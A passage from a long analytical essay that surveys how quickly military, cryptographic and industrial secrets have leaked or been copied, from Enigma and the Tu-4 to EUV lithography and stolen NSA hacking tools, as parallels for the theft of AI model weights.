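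The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser 2026) supports caution about disclosing discoveries, because people need time to fix the systems at risk. But she opposes slowing down discovery itself, because ciphers earn trust by surviving attacks and because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies. Neither she nor the two AI companies are neutral, since she co-founded a company that sells encryption products and they want to continue their research.

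The older cases mostly support her. Outsiders rediscovered public-key cryptography and differential cryptanalysis without any leak, and a pause at GCHQ in 1970 would not have stopped Diffie and Hellman. But these rediscoveries took between two and sixteen years, and even two years would be valuable now. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their ciphers in the first half of 2027, and many banks, governments and manufacturers will need longer. A pause would help if the leading American companies are well ahead of everyone else and might be robbed, but it would do harm if a rival is only months behind, because defenders would then know less about what is coming. The short gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is weak evidence of how far behind everyone else is, since both have some of the best models in the world.

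New ciphers also cannot protect old messages. The NSA warns, in an announcement quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Anyone who recorded encrypted messages in 2020 can read them once they learn how to break the cipher that was used.

### Why the holder often cannot tell

A rival who works out a secret independently never touches the holder's files, so even a perfect search of the holder's computers would find no evidence of it. GCHQ learned that others had public-key cryptography only because Diffie and Hellman published it. If a Soviet mathematician had found it in 1972 and written it up for the KGB, GCHQ would probably have kept believing that no one else had it. Theft of signing keys or hacking tools, by contrast, may leave traces of a break-in.

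Rivals who can read a cipher also work hard to hide that they can. Before attacking a supply convoy whose route they had learned from Enigma, British commanders often sent a reconnaissance plane so that the crews would think the plane had found them. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, suspected more than once that Britain was reading his messages, but his experts blamed radar, spies or captured documents. He still had a fourth wheel added to the submarines' Enigma machines in February 1942, and for ten months Bletchley Park could read almost none of their Atlantic messages.

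Britain also kept using a cipher after it had been broken. German codebreakers read much of the Allied convoy traffic from early 1942 until June 1943, when the Royal Navy changed its cipher. The British discovered the leak mainly by reading German Enigma messages that contained information from British signals. Without those messages, they would have had to guess from shipping losses, which had plenty of other possible explanations.

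A rival's precautions can hint at what it secretly knows, but they are ambiguous evidence. In 2015 the NSA dropped a popular size of elliptic curve from its list of ciphers for secret government information and kept a larger one. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the agency already knew about the weakness that the AI companies found. He notes that the NSA's December 2026 advice still allows the ciphers on the 2015 list as a stopgap. The history of DES shows that the agency can keep such knowledge secret for that long. But it also had an innocent reason to prefer larger keys, because they give a wider safety margin against attacks nobody has thought of yet. Whitehouse called the discovery new, though an official who knew otherwise might have said the same.

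The companies withholding the 2026 weakness have no better way of knowing who else has it. They can check who opened their own files and watch for researchers who suddenly stop publishing on elliptic curves, just as Soviet physicists noticed when others stopped publishing on fission, but they cannot see what another country has found with its own model. A developer guarding its weights can look for signs that someone copied the file, but it has no similar way to learn that a rival has privately trained an equally good model.

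## Stealth aircraft and copied weapons

Unlike codebreakers, who can work for decades without leaving their own country, an air force has to send its aircraft near enemies, where some land or crash. On 29 July 1944 an American B-29 bomber with electrical trouble landed at Vladivostok after a raid on Manchuria. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and did not want to provoke it, so it held the crew for months. It also kept the bomber permanently. The United States had refused several Soviet requests for heavy bombers, but two more B-29s landed intact later that year, which gave Soviet engineers three of the best heavy bombers in the world.

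### Weapons copied from a captured example

On 22 June 1945 the Soviet government ordered an exact copy of the B-29, later named the Tu-4. Its designer, Andrei Tupolev, wanted to finish his own bomber, but Stalin insisted on a copy because one change to the design would force others and delay the work. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, Tupolev's team took one B-29 apart, kept another for reference and flew a third. They photographed and analysed about 105,000 parts, made 40,000 detailed drawings, and sent orders to more than 900 factories and institutes.

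Soviet mills could not roll aluminium to the American thickness of a sixteenth of an inch, so Tupolev used sheets between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres thick, depending on the strength each part needed. The finished bomber was only about 1 per cent heavier than a B-29. He fitted Soviet engines developed from an American design that the Soviet Union had licensed before the war. No Soviet factory could make the huge tyres, so agents bought war-surplus ones in the West.

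The Tu-4 first flew on 19 May 1947, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), two years and ten months after the landing at Vladivostok and just under two years after the order to copy the B-29. Three Tu-4s flew over an air show near Moscow that August. Western observers hoped they were the missing B-29s until a passenger version appeared behind them. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* dates the bomber's entry into service to 1948 and full operation to mid-1949. By then, about five years after the capture, jets were making it obsolete.

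The Soviet Union took a little less time to copy the Sidewinder, an American missile that homes in on the heat of a jet engine. *Freedom's "Flying Snake"* (Young, 2021) dates the missile's first successful firing to September 1953 and its full deployment on American carriers to July 1956. In August 1958 the United States rushed some to Taiwan, whose pilots first used them against Chinese fighters that September. According to The War Zone's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait*, one hit a MiG-17 without exploding, and the Chinese pilot flew home with it. Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, one of the Soviet engineers who copied it, compared the Sidewinder to "a university offering a course in missile construction technology". Their copy, the K-13, entered limited service in 1960 according to Amusing Planet's *How The Soviets Stole And Copied The American Sidewinder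 Missile* (2024), though other accounts give 1961.

The Sidewinder was a good candidate for copying because a small navy team had deliberately kept it simple and built it mostly from existing parts. Its secrets were also useful for evading it. Young writes that North Vietnamese pilots knew the missile's specifications from Soviet espionage and, when they saw a launch, turned too sharply for it to follow. The share of Sidewinders that destroyed their target fell from around 60 per cent over the Taiwan Strait to between 10 and 15 per cent by late 1968, though tropical heat, rough handling and poor training also contributed.

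### How an aircraft hides from radar

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echo. Engineers measure the strength of an aircraft's echo by its radar cross-section, the area of an imaginary reflector that would send back the same signal. The waves spread out on the way to the aircraft and again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance and is sixteen times weaker at twice the distance.

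Small reductions in an aircraft's radar cross-section do little to hide it. Halving the cross-section shortens the distance at which a radar can detect the aircraft by only 16 per cent. To cut that distance to a tenth, designers have to make the cross-section ten thousand times smaller. A radar that can detect a fighter with a cross-section of one square metre from 200 kilometres away can detect one with a cross-section of one square centimetre from 20 kilometres away.

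Most of the reduction in radar reflection comes from the aircraft's shape. A flat panel reflects radio waves much as a mirror reflects light, so a panel tilted away from the radar sends nearly all of them in another direction. Right-angled corners, such as the join between a wing and an upright tail fin, send waves straight back, and so do the spinning blades at the front of a jet engine. Designers therefore slant the fins and hide the engines. They also cover the aircraft in materials that turn some of the remaining radio energy into heat.

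Once the panels send their main reflections away from the radar, much of the remaining echo comes from the edges. Physical optics, the standard method for calculating reflections, treated each part of a surface as if it belonged to an endless flat sheet, which gives wrong answers near an edge. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out a correction for the extra electric currents that flow there in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (1962). The book was an ordinary scientific text for physicists, radio engineers and advanced students, and Soviet officials let him publish it, apparently because they saw no military use for it.

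The US Air Force had the book translated in 1971 and did not classify the translation. A few years later Denys Overholser, a mathematician at Lockheed, used Ufimtsev's equations in a computer program that predicted the radar cross-section of a proposed shape. IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction* credits the theory with a central role in Lockheed's design methods. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret aircraft division, the Skunk Works, called it the "Rosetta Stone" of stealth. The Soviet Union had published the theory thirteen years before Lockheed needed it, but applying it also required a fast computer and someone who wanted to build a stealth aircraft.

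### Have Blue and the F-117

Lockheed's early program could handle only flat surfaces, so its engineers designed an aircraft made of flat panels, which they nicknamed the Hopeless Diamond. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, the Skunk Works' most famous designer, thought it would never fly, and it could not have flown without a computer making constant small corrections. Lockheed built two small test aircraft under the code name Have Blue, and the first flew in December 1977. Airman magazine's *Airframe* gives that date for the F-117, the attack aircraft that followed.

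Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-117 Nighthawk* dates the start of F-117 development to November 1978. Lockheed took many parts from existing aircraft to save time. The F-117 first flew on 18 June 1981 and was ready for operations in October 1983, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Lockheed F-117A Nighthawk*.

In August 1980, after leaks to the press, Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed that the United States was developing aircraft that radar could hardly detect. Outsiders still had to guess what they looked like. In 1986 a toy company sold a model of a smoothly curved "F-19 stealth fighter", which looked nothing like the real aircraft, the F-117. The Air Force kept the F-117 at a remote base in Nevada and flew it only at night.

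The Air Force released a photograph of the F-117 in November 1988, ten years after development began and five years after the aircraft entered service. Pilots could then train in daylight. The F-117 first saw combat in Panama in December 1989, more than a year after the Air Force disclosed its existence. Iraq did not shoot any down in the 1991 Gulf War.

A Yugoslav missile crew shot down an F-117 near Belgrade on 27 March 1999, using a Soviet missile system from the early 1960s. Boyne, a former director of the National Air and Space Museum, writes that radar could detect an F-117 but had great difficulty tracking it. The crew was able to hit the stealth aircraft without learning how to build one because the crew's radar used a long wavelength, against which the F-117's shape worked less well, and American pilots had been flying predictable routes.

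### What outsiders obtained

The political scientists Gilli and Gilli report in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that China obtained the downed F-117. It could only have obtained part of the aircraft, since large pieces are in a museum in Belgrade. But Chinese engineers could probably examine American stealth materials from then on, almost eighteen years after the F-117's first flight.

China also got help from Noshir Gowadia, an American engineer who had worked on the B-2 stealth bomber at Northrop and left the company in 1986. According to AFOSI's *OSI PJ key in Noshir Gowadia espionage case*, he made six trips to China between 2003 and 2005 to help design an exhaust nozzle for a cruise missile. The nozzle made the missile harder to detect by its heat. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hawaii Man Sentenced to 32 Years in Prison for Providing Defense Information* records that investigators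 searched his home in October 2005, a jury convicted him in 2010, and a judge sentenced him to 32 years in prison in January 2011. China was still willing to pay for his knowledge about seventeen years after he left Northrop.

Hackers took far more than Gowadia could have remembered. According to Gilli and Gilli, Chinese intruders entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty to helping hackers steal data on military aircraft from Boeing and other American contractors between 2008 and 2014.

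Iran captured an RQ-170, an American stealth drone, nearly whole in December 2011. Iranian officials said their forces had taken control of it, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Iran displayed a copy in 2014 and said later that year that it had flown one. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that closely resembled the RQ-170. Copying the drone's shape evidently took about three years, about as long as the Tu-4 took to reach its first flight. Nobody outside Iran has shown that the copy is as hard to detect as the original.

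China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, first flew in January 2011 and entered service in 2017. Russia's Su-57 flew a year earlier but did not enter regular service until December 2020. Neither is a copy in the way the Tu-4 was. China launched the J-20 project in the late 1990s, so its engineers had probably settled the basic shape before much of the data stolen in the intrusions arrived. The data could still have helped them with materials, electronics and later versions.

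### Why stolen designs may not be enough

Gilli and Gilli tried to explain why so much theft had produced so little. Scholars of international relations had generally assumed that a rising country could copy its rivals' weapons quickly and cheaply, because someone else had already paid for the research and made the mistakes. Gilli and Gilli reply that copying works this way only if the copier's industry can use the information and the information contains most of what the copier needs. They argue that modern weapons have become too complex for either condition to hold.

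"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" compares China with imperial Germany. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made every earlier one obsolete. Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade, and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the new design, but it still had battleships of similar quality within three to five years. When the two fleets fought at Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells hit their targets, compared with 2.3 per cent of German shells.

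China's J-20 took about twenty years to enter service, roughly as long as the American F-22 it was meant to rival. When Gilli and Gilli wrote, the J-20 still had weaker engines than the F-22, and its sides and rear were easier for radar to detect. China had spent about $22 billion on military jet engines between 2010 and 2015 without producing the engine it wanted. The J-20 was not much cheaper than the F-22, at an estimated $100–120 million each against $143 million.

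Their explanation is partly about precision. Three screws on the F-117 that were not quite tight, and stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch, could spoil the aircraft's stealth. The knowledge is also spread across more people than before. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, but more than 6,000 worked on the newer F-35, so one defector could bring only a small fraction of the team's knowledge. Software makes copying harder too. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, and the F-22 had 1.7 million. An engineer can take apart a captured wing and see how it works, but cannot do the same with a program that only functions together with the rest of the aircraft.

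The general point is convincing, but some of the evidence is weaker. Gilli and Gilli say that combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. But the B-29 of 1944 already had 105,000 by Smithsonian magazine's count, and the Soviet Union copied it in two years. Some of the difference between the German and Chinese cases must also come from where each country started. Germany had Krupp, which made some of the best guns and armour in the world, while China in the 1990s was still building aircraft based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s.

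Another of their examples shows that a copier can sometimes buy the equipment it lacks. American traitors gave the Soviet Union information about quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union illegally bought suitable machines from Toshiba's machine-tool company in Japan.

They also cite a 2017 American study, which estimated that restarting F-22 production six years after it stopped would cost about $10 billion. They take this to mean that even the country that invented the aircraft could not easily copy it. But much of that cost would come from rebuilding production lines and finding suppliers, rather than from relearning how to build the aircraft.

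*From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), a review in the Asian affairs magazine *The Diplomat*, accepts the argument for the most advanced systems but objects that much of the military technology that spreads between countries is simpler. The K-13 supports this objection, since it became the standard short-range missile of the Soviet bloc without matching the best Sidewinders.

The argument applies less to stolen model weights, which are a finished product, as the first captured B-29 was. Soviet test pilots flew that plane after studying its manuals for a few weeks with an English dictionary, and it stayed in use for almost a decade. The Soviet Union needed 900 factories only because it wanted to build hundreds of copies.

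### China's progress since 2019

CNAS (2019), an American think tank, warned that China might match American military technology, which the Soviet Union never did. Events since have mostly supported that warning. China began fitting its J-20 stealth fighter with better engines of its own instead of relying on Russian ones. By 2025 outside analysts thought it had well over 200 J-20s, more than all the F-22s ever built. That year it also showed a second stealth fighter, the J-35, taking off from an aircraft carrier. In December 2024 people in Chengdu photographed a large tailless aircraft that looked like the prototype of a still more advanced design.

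The Spectator's opinion piece *The frightening advance of China’s military capabilities* goes much further. It claims that Chinese military research has overtaken the West's, and points to the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when Pakistani pilots in Chinese J-10C fighters shot down at least one of India's French-built Rafales. But the J-10C is not a stealth aircraft, and the result also depended on missiles, radar and tactics. No J-20 has fought an F-22, and nobody can measure an aircraft's radar cross-section from photographs.

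Gilli and Gilli argued that China could not catch up in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, not that it would fail, and two decades of work on the J-20 fit that. Their expectation that China would not erode the American lead "any time soon" now looks less accurate. They also treated copying and developing as alternatives, when China did both. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) found that the Chinese military still put most of its technical effort into using inventions from elsewhere, through theft, purchase and reverse engineering. The Diplomat's *Without Foreign Military Tech, Where Would China's Military Be* (2016) described the J-20 as both dependent on American information and a real engineering achievement. Years of trying to copy foreign aircraft probably helped Chinese engineers learn to rely less on copying.

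### Why some parts of stealth stayed secret longer

Depending on which secret is meant, stealth stayed secret for anything from no time at all to 34 years.

| Secret | Counted from | Ended | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ufimtsev's theory | 1962 | 1962, when he published it | none |
| American work on stealth aircraft | December 1977, first Have Blue flight | August 1980, Brown's statement | 2 years 8 months |
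| Existence of the F-117 | November 1978, start of development | November 1988, photograph released | 10 years |
| Materials and construction of the F-117 | June 1981, first flight | March 1999, one shot down | 17 years 9 months, if nobody stole them sooner |
| Ability to field a stealth combat aircraft | October 1983, F-117 in service | 2017, J-20 in service | about 34 years |

The Pentagon task force guessed that a tightly held secret would last five years. The fact that the United States was working on stealth came out sooner than that, but the F-117 itself stayed secret for longer.

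The existence of the F-117 programme was hard to hide because thousands of people built, flew and guarded the aircraft. Secrecy restricted it to flying at night and kept it away from other units that might have to fight alongside it. Once the Air Force had a working fleet, it had its own reasons to reveal the aircraft. A photograph also gave rivals little help beyond confirming that flat panels worked.

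Others could find even that idea for themselves. In 1981, a few years after Lockheed had the same basic idea, engineers at the West German company MBB began work on a stealth aircraft made of flat panels, apparently without knowing about the F-117. They showed a large model to American officers in 1987, but West Germany dropped the project soon afterwards and never built the aircraft.

Stealth aircraft took rivals the longest to match because they required engines, software, precise factories and billions of dollars as well as the idea. Part of the 34-year delay was due to lack of money and a late start rather than secrecy or difficulty. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and Russia had little money for new fighters for years afterwards. China did not start the J-20 until the late 1990s, about fifteen years after the F-117 entered service.

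## Leakage between companies since the 1970s

Rival companies usually learn about each other's technology much sooner than rival air forces do. In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic study of how fast such information leaks, based on data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about the nature and workings of a new product or process within about a year.

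Suppose a firm decides in January 2000 to develop a new plastic and finishes it in January 2003. By these averages, its rivals would hear about the project by the middle of 2001, while the firm was still working on it, and would understand the plastic by early 2004.

Firms can only report leaks they know about, so some information may have leaked sooner than Mansfield's figures suggest. The averages also cover new products and processes in general, so a firm's most closely guarded secrets may last much longer.

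### Knowing how something works and being able to make it

Understanding a rival's product is only part of the work of copying it. In 1981 Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitating an innovation cost about two-thirds as much as developing it, and that patents raised the cost further. Mansfield's one-year figure is therefore closer to the time before a first unauthorised copy exists than to the time before a rival first has a comparable capability.

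*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) measured how long researchers took to build on each other's work by counting the years before other papers cited theirs. It covered 2.4 million scientific papers from 110 American universities and 230,000 from 200 companies, all published between 1981 and 1999. When one company's scientists cited another's, the most common lag was 3.3 years. For patents from the same companies, it was 4.8 years.

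The most common lag is shorter than the average one. In their model, the chance that a new paper cites a paper from L years earlier is proportional to e<sup>−aL</sup> × (1 − e<sup>−bL</sup>). The first factor falls as the older paper goes out of date, and the second rises as news of it spreads. When b is very small, as it was in their data, citations peak after about 1/a years, but the average lag is about 2/a years. The average lag was therefore nearly seven years for company science and nearly ten for patents.

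These lags do not measure how long a secret lasted, because the papers and patents were public. They include the time researchers needed to use the information and publish their own work. When scientists cited papers from their own company, which they could read before publication, the most common lag was still 1.8 years. That leaves about a year and a half for everything that slowed outsiders down, including journal delays and any time companies held papers back.

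The same kind of science took about twice as long to reach the slowest industry as the fastest. It spread quickly to drug, communications and electrical equipment companies, and slowly to makers of metals and machinery. Adams and colleagues found shorter delays where companies did more research of their own, which suggests that a company needs its own experts to use what others discover.

### Engineers who swap secrets

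Companies also share some of their know-how on purpose. For *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), von Hippel interviewed managers at eleven American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. The eleven included the four largest firms and six that he picked at random. Managers at all ten of these firms said they traded know-how with other mills, sometimes with direct competitors.

An engineer with a problem would telephone someone he had met at a conference. The other engineer would usually help if the caller knew enough to return the favour one day, but would refuse if the information seemed vital to his own firm. Some mills trained competitors' workers free of charge or sent their own staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. Senior managers generally knew about this and approved.

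The eleventh firm, Quanex, did not trade and let no visitors into its plant. Von Hippel had added it because other mills named it as an exception. Quanex said it competed with makers of specialty steel, among whom secrecy was normal. From his early interviews in other industries, trading seemed common among aerospace firms but rare or absent among makers of powdered metal parts.

One minimill that was usually open about its methods kept a minor rolling technique secret for several years. The technique let it roll a shape that some customers wanted and no other minimill could make, so the firm earned an extra $140 a ton, at a time when a ton of ordinary wire rod cost about $284 to make. It apparently lost this advantage, to the fury of its sales department, when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade association meeting.

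That technique lasted several times longer than Mansfield's average, although a single case from an interview can't show how common this was. Firms seem to have shared much of their know-how because they got something in return, and kept secret the little they thought really mattered. An AI researcher might trade a training trick in the same way, but is very unlikely to consider a copy of the weights a small favour.

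### Secret patents in the Second World War

Between July 1940 and August 1945 the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders for about 11,200 patent applications on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. An inventor who disclosed the invention risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The Patent Office lifted most of the orders on 30 November 1945.

Gross (2019), in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, tested whether these inventions had reached print early. He identified about 8,500 of the secret applications in government archives, along with 20,000 that officials had reviewed but not made secret. He then listed words that first appeared in patent titles among applications filed between 1940 and 1945, and looked up how often each occurred per year in the books Google has scanned. Removing words that were already common left 945.

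Before 1945, the use of words from secret patents followed much the same trend as that of words from other patents. In 1945 the use of words from secret patents jumped, and it stayed higher until at least 1955. Words from applications that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such jump, which makes it less likely that authors had simply become more interested in military technology. Gross concludes that the secrecy orders kept the inventions out of public view.

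His test is weak evidence of what foreign governments knew, since spies do not publish what they steal. Tracking a word can also be a poor way to track a secret. Gross gives "fission" and "penicillin" as examples of words from secret patents, but scientists had published the discovery of fission by early 1939, and Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in 1929. The patents presumably covered particular uses or methods. Since most of the orders ended in 1945, the study can't show whether these inventions would have stayed secret for much more than five years.

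Secrecy also held back other inventors, as the Pentagon's task force complained in 1970. Among firms without government research contracts, a secret patent filed in 1945 was 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than one filed in 1940, which had stayed secret for much longer. New terms from secret chemical patents were almost entirely missing from DuPont's product catalogues in 1944 and 1946, but this gap had disappeared by 1949. Some firms moved their research out of the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960.

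### What East Germany gained from spying

East Germany spied on Western industry because Western governments restricted the sale of advanced technology to communist countries. Its foreign intelligence service kept a database of information from its sources. The records for 1970 to 1989 survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck, and they contain 189,725 items, each with a date, a source and keywords. Many of the informants were mid-ranking engineers.

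Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used this database to test whether East German industries caught up with West German ones in productivity (how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment) faster after they received more stolen information. They estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if the ratio was 35 per cent, it would have been about 30 per cent without the spying.

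Most of the gain came from relatively few high-quality items. Industries that were already close to West German standards benefited most, which fits Gilli and Gilli's argument that a copier needs a capable industry of its own.

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. In an earlier version of the paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) called the overall effect "quantitatively modest", but they found a much larger effect in electronics. They put the productivity gap with West Germany in that industry at 416 per cent in 1989 and estimated that it would have been 562 per cent without the spying. They also checked whether the stolen information predicted changes in the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, which had not received it. It did not, so the result probably does not just reflect the spies' choice of industries in which West Germany was slowing down.

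Spying hurt East Germany as well, because it tended to replace the country's own research. Even with two decades of stolen information, East German electronics remained very far behind.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Chip-making shows how long a lead can last when rivals know roughly how a technology works. Manufacturers use light to print circuits on silicon. For the finest circuits, including those on the best AI chips, they use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that can do this. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) says that ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, but that the first commercial chips made with EUV came only in 2019.

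Each machine weighs about 180 tons and costs around $250 million. Inside it, lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second and turn it into a plasma, which gives off the light. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors that focus the light, and each one takes months to produce.

ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Dutch government to block such sales. China has instead hired people who know the machines. From 2019 it offered experts working abroad signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Its recruits included recently retired ASML engineers and Lin Nan, the company's former head of light source technology. One engineer who joined a secret laboratory in Shenzhen received an identity card in a false name, and found former colleagues there who were also using aliases.

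The laboratory also bought second-hand parts from older ASML machines, sometimes through intermediaries who hid the real buyer. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components while cameras film their desks. According to Reuters' sources, the team could hardly have reverse-engineered the machines without the ASML veterans, much as American mill owners had needed Samuel Slater.

Trade secret law has been little help to ASML. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it had accused of theft. The engineer filed for bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing with government support.

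By early 2025 the Shenzhen team had a prototype that filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light. By December it had still not made a working chip, mainly because the team could not get mirrors as good as Zeiss's.

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told ASML that it suspected a complete EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied it, and the department has published no evidence. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reported that the rumour met with ridicule. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a whole machine would give China only part of what it needs. Engineers could learn from the components and some of the design choices. But thousands of processes have to work together with almost no room for error, and a small change in temperature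 or vibration can ruin the chips. China would still lack ASML's suppliers, maintenance staff and years of trial and error.

China made more visible progress with older technology. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the country began producing its own immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and print less finely than EUV machines. In October a Shanghai company, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said was 90 per cent Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) gives its power as 15 watts, while ASML's commercial machines use sources of several hundred watts.

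Estimates of how far China still has to go differ widely. Reuters reported the two earliest in the table below. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports both October estimates. The Zeiss estimate comes from the German news item *EUV-Lithografie-Technologie* (2026), and ASML's comes from 快科技's Chinese report *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026).

| Date | Who | Estimate |
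|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Chinese government | Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028 |
| December 2025 | People close to the project | Working chips by 2030 |
| September 2026 | A senior manager at Zeiss | China is about 15 years behind |
| October 2026 | Langdao Silex | A commercial light source in three to five years |
| October 2026 | Outside experts | Doubtful that China can develop a viable machine within ten years |
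| November 2026 | Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive | China's advanced chip technology is 10 to 15 years behind |

These forecasts, like those of the Soviet bomb, refer to different milestones. A prototype that prints a few working chips is much easier to build than a machine that a factory can run day and night. Most of the forecasters also have something to gain. Chinese developers want funding, and Fouquet argues that the West should keep China some generations behind without cutting it off completely, a policy that would let ASML keep selling it older machines.

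China could plausibly make its first working EUV chip around 2030, since it has hired people who already know how ASML solved many of the problems. That would be eleven years after the first commercial EUV chips. A machine that could compete with ASML's would probably take much longer.

Secrecy explains only part of ASML's lead. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, faced no export ban and still do not sell EUV machines. China has partly got around its lack of EUV machines. Its largest chip-maker, SMIC, prints fairly advanced chips with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, although this costs more and spoils more chips. A thief with stolen model weights would only need to get hold of finished chips, which are much easier to smuggle than a 180-ton machine.

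## Stolen hacking tools, source code and cryptographic keys

Hacking tools, companies' source code and cryptographic keys are the closest historical parallels to model weights. A hacking tool, for example, is a computer program, so someone who steals a copy can use it without the suppliers, mirrors and years of practice that an EUV machine requires.

Many hacking tools rely on exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in ordinary software such as Windows. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. An exploit works until the maker finds out about the flaw and customers install the fix, which can take years on neglected computers.

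### The NSA's tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools that belonged to the Equation Group, security researchers' name for a team widely believed to work for the NSA. The last large batch, published in April 2017, included EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the NSA had used it for more than five years. Microsoft had released a fix a month before the leak, but many organisations had not installed it. Criminals and states used the published tools in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of May and June 2017, each of which did billions of dollars of damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

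The thieves had probably held the files for some time before the first batch appeared. Security expert Schneier's *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak*, written at the time, dated the theft to 2013, so about three years may have passed before anyone outside knew. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the files.

Other groups had some of the tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. According to Symantec's *Buckeye*, a hacking group of the same name used a version of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group tool, in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published it. Axios links the group to China. Buckeye's version was different from the published one, and Symantec thinks the group may have rebuilt it from traces of an American attack, which would mean the NSA revealed the tool by using it.

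A second Chinese group had copied an American exploit even earlier. According to the timeline in *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014* (Schneier, 2021), the Equation Group built the exploit, EpMe, in 2013. Check Point's *Jian* found that the Chinese group cloned it in 2014 and used the clone from 2015 until Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017. The exploit was therefore exclusive to the Equation Group for about a year, although the public did not learn of the clone until 2021.

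### Two insiders

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had worked on the tools, had copied the files in April 2016. The CIA did not notice for eleven months, until WikiLeaks announced that it had them. According to an internal review that October, the agency might still not have known about the theft if the thief had quietly given the data to a foreign state. The review's estimate of how much he took ranged from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes. In 2024 a judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes.

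Peter Williams stole hacking tools from his employer, L3Harris Trenchant, between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to a Russian broker, according to The Record's *Former Trenchant exec pleads guilty to selling cyber exploits to Russian broker*. Trenchant finds flaws and builds exploits for the United States and its allies. Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before he joined the company that became Trenchant (Uren, 2025), and he became its general manager. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* says that he took eight exploit components and sold them for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and that the broker's customers include the Russian government. Williams admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million.

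Trenchant learned in October 2024 that an unauthorised broker had one of its products. It put Williams in charge of finding the leak, prosecutors said, and he kept stealing into 2025. His contracts promised him regular payments for supporting the tools after the sale. The buyer evidently expected to need help keeping the tools working when a target's software changed. Someone who steals model weights has less need for such support, because the model will keep running on the same chips even if other people change their software.

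### Stolen source code

Source code is the text that programmers write and that finished software is built from. In 2006 thieves took the source code for several Symantec security products and for pcAnywhere, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Symantec established this only in January 2012, when hackers threatened to publish the code. The company then advised customers to stop using pcAnywhere until it had fixed some flaws, so code that was nearly six years old could still put people at risk.

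In October 2021 someone posted 125 gigabytes of data from Twitch, a video-streaming site owned by Amazon, including what appeared to be all of its source code. The leak did not lead to a rival version of Twitch. Having the files did not give anyone the streamers, viewers and data centres that made up most of the site's value.

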